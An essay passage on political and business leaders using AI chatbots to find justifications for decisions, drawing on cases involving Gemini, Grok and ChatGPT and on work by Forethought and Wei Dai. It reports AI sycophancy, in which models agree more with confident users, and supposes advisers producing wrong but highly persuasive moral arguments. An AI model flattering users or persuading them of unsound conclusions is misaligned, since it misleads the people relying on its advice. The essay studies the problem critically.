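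During a political dispute in October 2026, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung published a reply from Google's Gemini to support his view that the heads of two investigative agencies should attend Cabinet meetings. According to the reply, the law places both agencies under the president's authority. Lee said he had used the chatbot to check legal facts, not to decide how to govern, according to *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026).

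An opposition politician, Na Kyung-won, also consulted Gemini, which warned her that using the president's authority to justify the officials' attendance could threaten their political neutrality. She accused Lee of framing his question to get the answer he wanted (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). Both replies may be correct, since a president can have legal authority over an agency and still damage its neutrality. Each politician published the answer that suited them. Chatbots can also give different replies to identical questions, so the disagreement does not prove that Lee's question was slanted.

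The wording of a prompt does affect sycophancy, however. TechTarget's *AI sycophancy* describes a study by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, in which models showed almost no sycophancy when users asked a question. When they stated the same claim as their opinion, sycophancy was 24 percentage points higher, and the gap widened as users expressed more certainty. If leaders write to chatbots as confidently as they speak in public, they will get more agreement than hesitant users do.

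A neutral question can also leave out what matters. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a report in *Time* that Donald Trump spent hours in December 2025 asking Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, about his presidency and legacy, and also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok replied that many would probably celebrate. The following month Trump ordered the operation, celebrations broke out, and officials said he came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

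There is no evidence that Grok's answer determined the operation, and the answer seems to have been a reasonable prediction. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats, so he may have been leaning toward the capture before he asked. But a prediction that people will celebrate an operation doesn't show that it is lawful or wise. A leader who asks only questions with welcome answers can end up with a one-sided case even if every answer is accurate.

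In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, cited by TechTarget, 60 percent of executives said they regularly used AI for decisions. TechTarget warns particularly about decisions on staff, because an executive who asks how to handle an "obstructive" colleague gives the chatbot only one side of the quarrel. Cheng and colleagues studied similar personal disputes. No one has measured outside the laboratory how often AI advice changes what an executive does.

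### Four objections

AI advice may do more to inform leaders than to help them rationalize. In the broadest experiment on AI advice, by Conlon and Schwardmann, an ordinary chatbot moved people away from the choice they were leaning toward, even though the chatbot favored that choice. People who used AI at least weekly moved further than others, so experience did not make them more vulnerable. They were also less interested in talking to the chatbot about moral decisions than about other decisions, which would be surprising if they were looking for an excuse.

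This is a strong objection to the idea that ordinary chatbots push everyone toward what they already want, but it is weaker against the argument about obedient advisers. When the chatbot was told to support people's leanings, it no longer moderated their choices, though it did not make them more extreme either. A leader can give the same instructions. Leaders may also have less to learn from a chatbot. The moderating effect seemed larger among people who had misunderstood the task at first, though that difference could be due to chance. A minister who has already read three briefings on the flood may get little from a chatbot except help with her argument.

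Another objection is that rulers already have willing apologists. John Yoo supplied the legal case for harsh interrogation without AI. By the formula, a president whose lawyers can write 20 arguments, each with a 30 percent chance of convincing him, already has a better than 99 percent chance of finding a justification, and AI can hardly raise that. It should make more difference to a mayor, a junior minister or the head of a small company, who could not previously afford a skilled advocate.

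Even a president might gain from having obedient AI advisers justify decisions, because human advisers remember what they were asked to do, and their successors can withdraw their work, as Jack Goldsmith did with the Justice Department's memo on torture. A ruler who relied on AI would employ fewer people who could later change their minds, testify or resign.

An AI can also argue the other side or refuse. If pairing each argument with the best objection cut the minister's chance of accepting a weak argument from 50 to 10 percent, her chance of accepting at least one of five would fall from 97 to 41 percent. TechTarget recommends that executives ask for the strongest case for the opposite conclusion in a new conversation, so that their earlier assumptions do not influence the reply. But someone has to want the objections, and most of the advisers in Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's experiments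 did not choose to protect their judgment from their commission.

Developers could build AI advisers that raise objections, and some say they are trying to reduce sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, include an instruction not to change position just to agree with someone.

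Reducing sycophancy would not stop a model from obeying a leader who openly asks for a one-sided speech. Speechwriters and defense lawyers get such requests every day, and a developer could hardly forbid them without making the model useless for much legitimate work. The developer could train the model to mention serious objections anyway, or to refuse when the act being defended is illegal, but a leader could then look for a model that does neither.

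Finally, some small, old experiments suggest that people are persuaded less by arguments they receive than by arguments they compose. This objection is weaker for a leader who asks for arguments she agrees with, because people are most critical of arguments whose conclusions they reject. She would also have to present the case herself, and might come to believe it, as the competitive debaters did.

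AI can have some influence on a leader's case without writing all of it. In November 2026 a photographer caught an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking ChatGPT to make a speech "a little more emotive." Burnham's office replied that he writes most of his own speeches (Lloyd, 2026, *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’*). The aide's request concerned the speech's tone, not its reasons. But a leader who edits and delivers an AI's draft may come to think of its reasons as her own, especially if she asked for reasons she already half believed.

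These objections narrow the argument. It is strongest for a leader who has chosen a course, needs a public reason for it and has had trouble finding anyone to write one, and weakest for people who consult ordinary chatbots with an open mind and for rulers who already have plenty of skilled defenders.

### Would far abler advisers correct leaders' values?

Some people hope this problem will shrink as AI improves, because advisers much wiser than any human could show leaders where their values are mistaken. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom speculated that people have made slow progress on philosophical questions because the human brain is poorly suited to them. AI advisers might be better at such questions and less biased. If much moral disagreement comes from factual mistakes and bad reasoning, leaders who followed these advisers might come to agree with one another.

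In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research nonprofit Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse take this hope seriously but mostly reject it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes the future valuable and then pursuing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI will probably come to reason about ethics better than any human and could correct factual errors, but they doubt that leaders would want the rest of its advice.

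Politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong. Forethought expects many people to treat AI advisers the same way. A leader might allow reflection only within limits, for instance by ruling out any conclusion that conflicts with her religion or her nation's interests. Or she might want more power, in which case even excellent moral advice would be irrelevant to her.

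Even a leader who listened might not be persuaded, because an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not do so in an afternoon. Forethought compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. It also notes that long reflection could lead people with slightly different starting points to very different views. Two people who start near each other will still be close after each walks ten meters in any direction, but they may not be after 100 miles.

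Forethought's central argument holds whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be strange and demanding. If believing them motivates people to act, some will avoid learning them, much as participants in the wiggle room experiments avoided inconvenient facts. If it doesn't, leaders could learn what is right and carry on as before. If there are no objective moral truths, there is little reason to expect different leaders to reach the same conclusions through reflection.

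One could cite today's broad agreement on matters such as slavery as evidence that people's values improve, but Forethought thinks some of that agreement comes from pressure. For example, the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the American government pushed hard against it. In 1890 the Church's president had a revelation that it should stop. The revelation suited the Church's interests at the time, but most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If pressure from others helps improve people's values, a ruler who no longer has to fear anyone would lose that influence, however good her advisers.

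Forethought finds little sign so far that great wealth makes leaders more generous, though it might be expected to, since there is a limit to how much anyone can spend on themselves. It estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, when they could give about $800 billion without reducing their total wealth of $16 trillion. Future rulers might also have selfish or ideological wishes that no amount of wealth would satisfy, such as ever more monuments to themselves.

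Wei Dai's *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* describes a different problem, which could affect even a leader who sincerely wants to improve. Machine learning systems often fail in situations unlike those they learned from, and Dai sees no reason to think human values would not fail in the same way. An AI trying to help could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development cannot keep up. It could also respond to their requests with moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

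A calculation with invented numbers shows why persuasive errors are dangerous. Suppose the minister accepts 90 percent of sound arguments and 10 percent of unsound ones, and starts out thinking an argument is equally likely to be sound or unsound. If it convinces her, the chance that it is sound rises from 50 to 90 percent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1)). But if her adviser is so skilled that she also accepts 85 percent of its unsound arguments, the chance rises only from 50 to 51 percent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.85)), even though she would feel just as sure.

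Dai's problem is hard to fix by making advisers more capable, because their ability is what makes their errors persuasive. It might help if the adviser honestly pointed out weaknesses in its own arguments, or if the leader consulted independently developed systems that could criticize one another. Both remedies depend on the leader wanting criticism, and Forethought is pessimistic about that. There is no direct evidence for or against either view, because no one has such advisers yet.

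Other safeguards do not depend on the leader's good will. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) argues that there is no simple way to monitor whether a president uses AI well, and that the more powerful people are, the more they need to be part of a network that holds them to account. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests giving citizens superintelligent advisers too, so they can get good advice on keeping power democratically distributed. It also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that more than one branch of government oversee it.

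If the minister's opponents had advisers as able as hers, they could search for flaws in her case as easily as she had searched for arguments. Na's use of Gemini against Lee was a modest example. This safeguard would fail if the government decided which models its critics could use, or if voters asked their own advisers only for reasons to support the side they already preferred.
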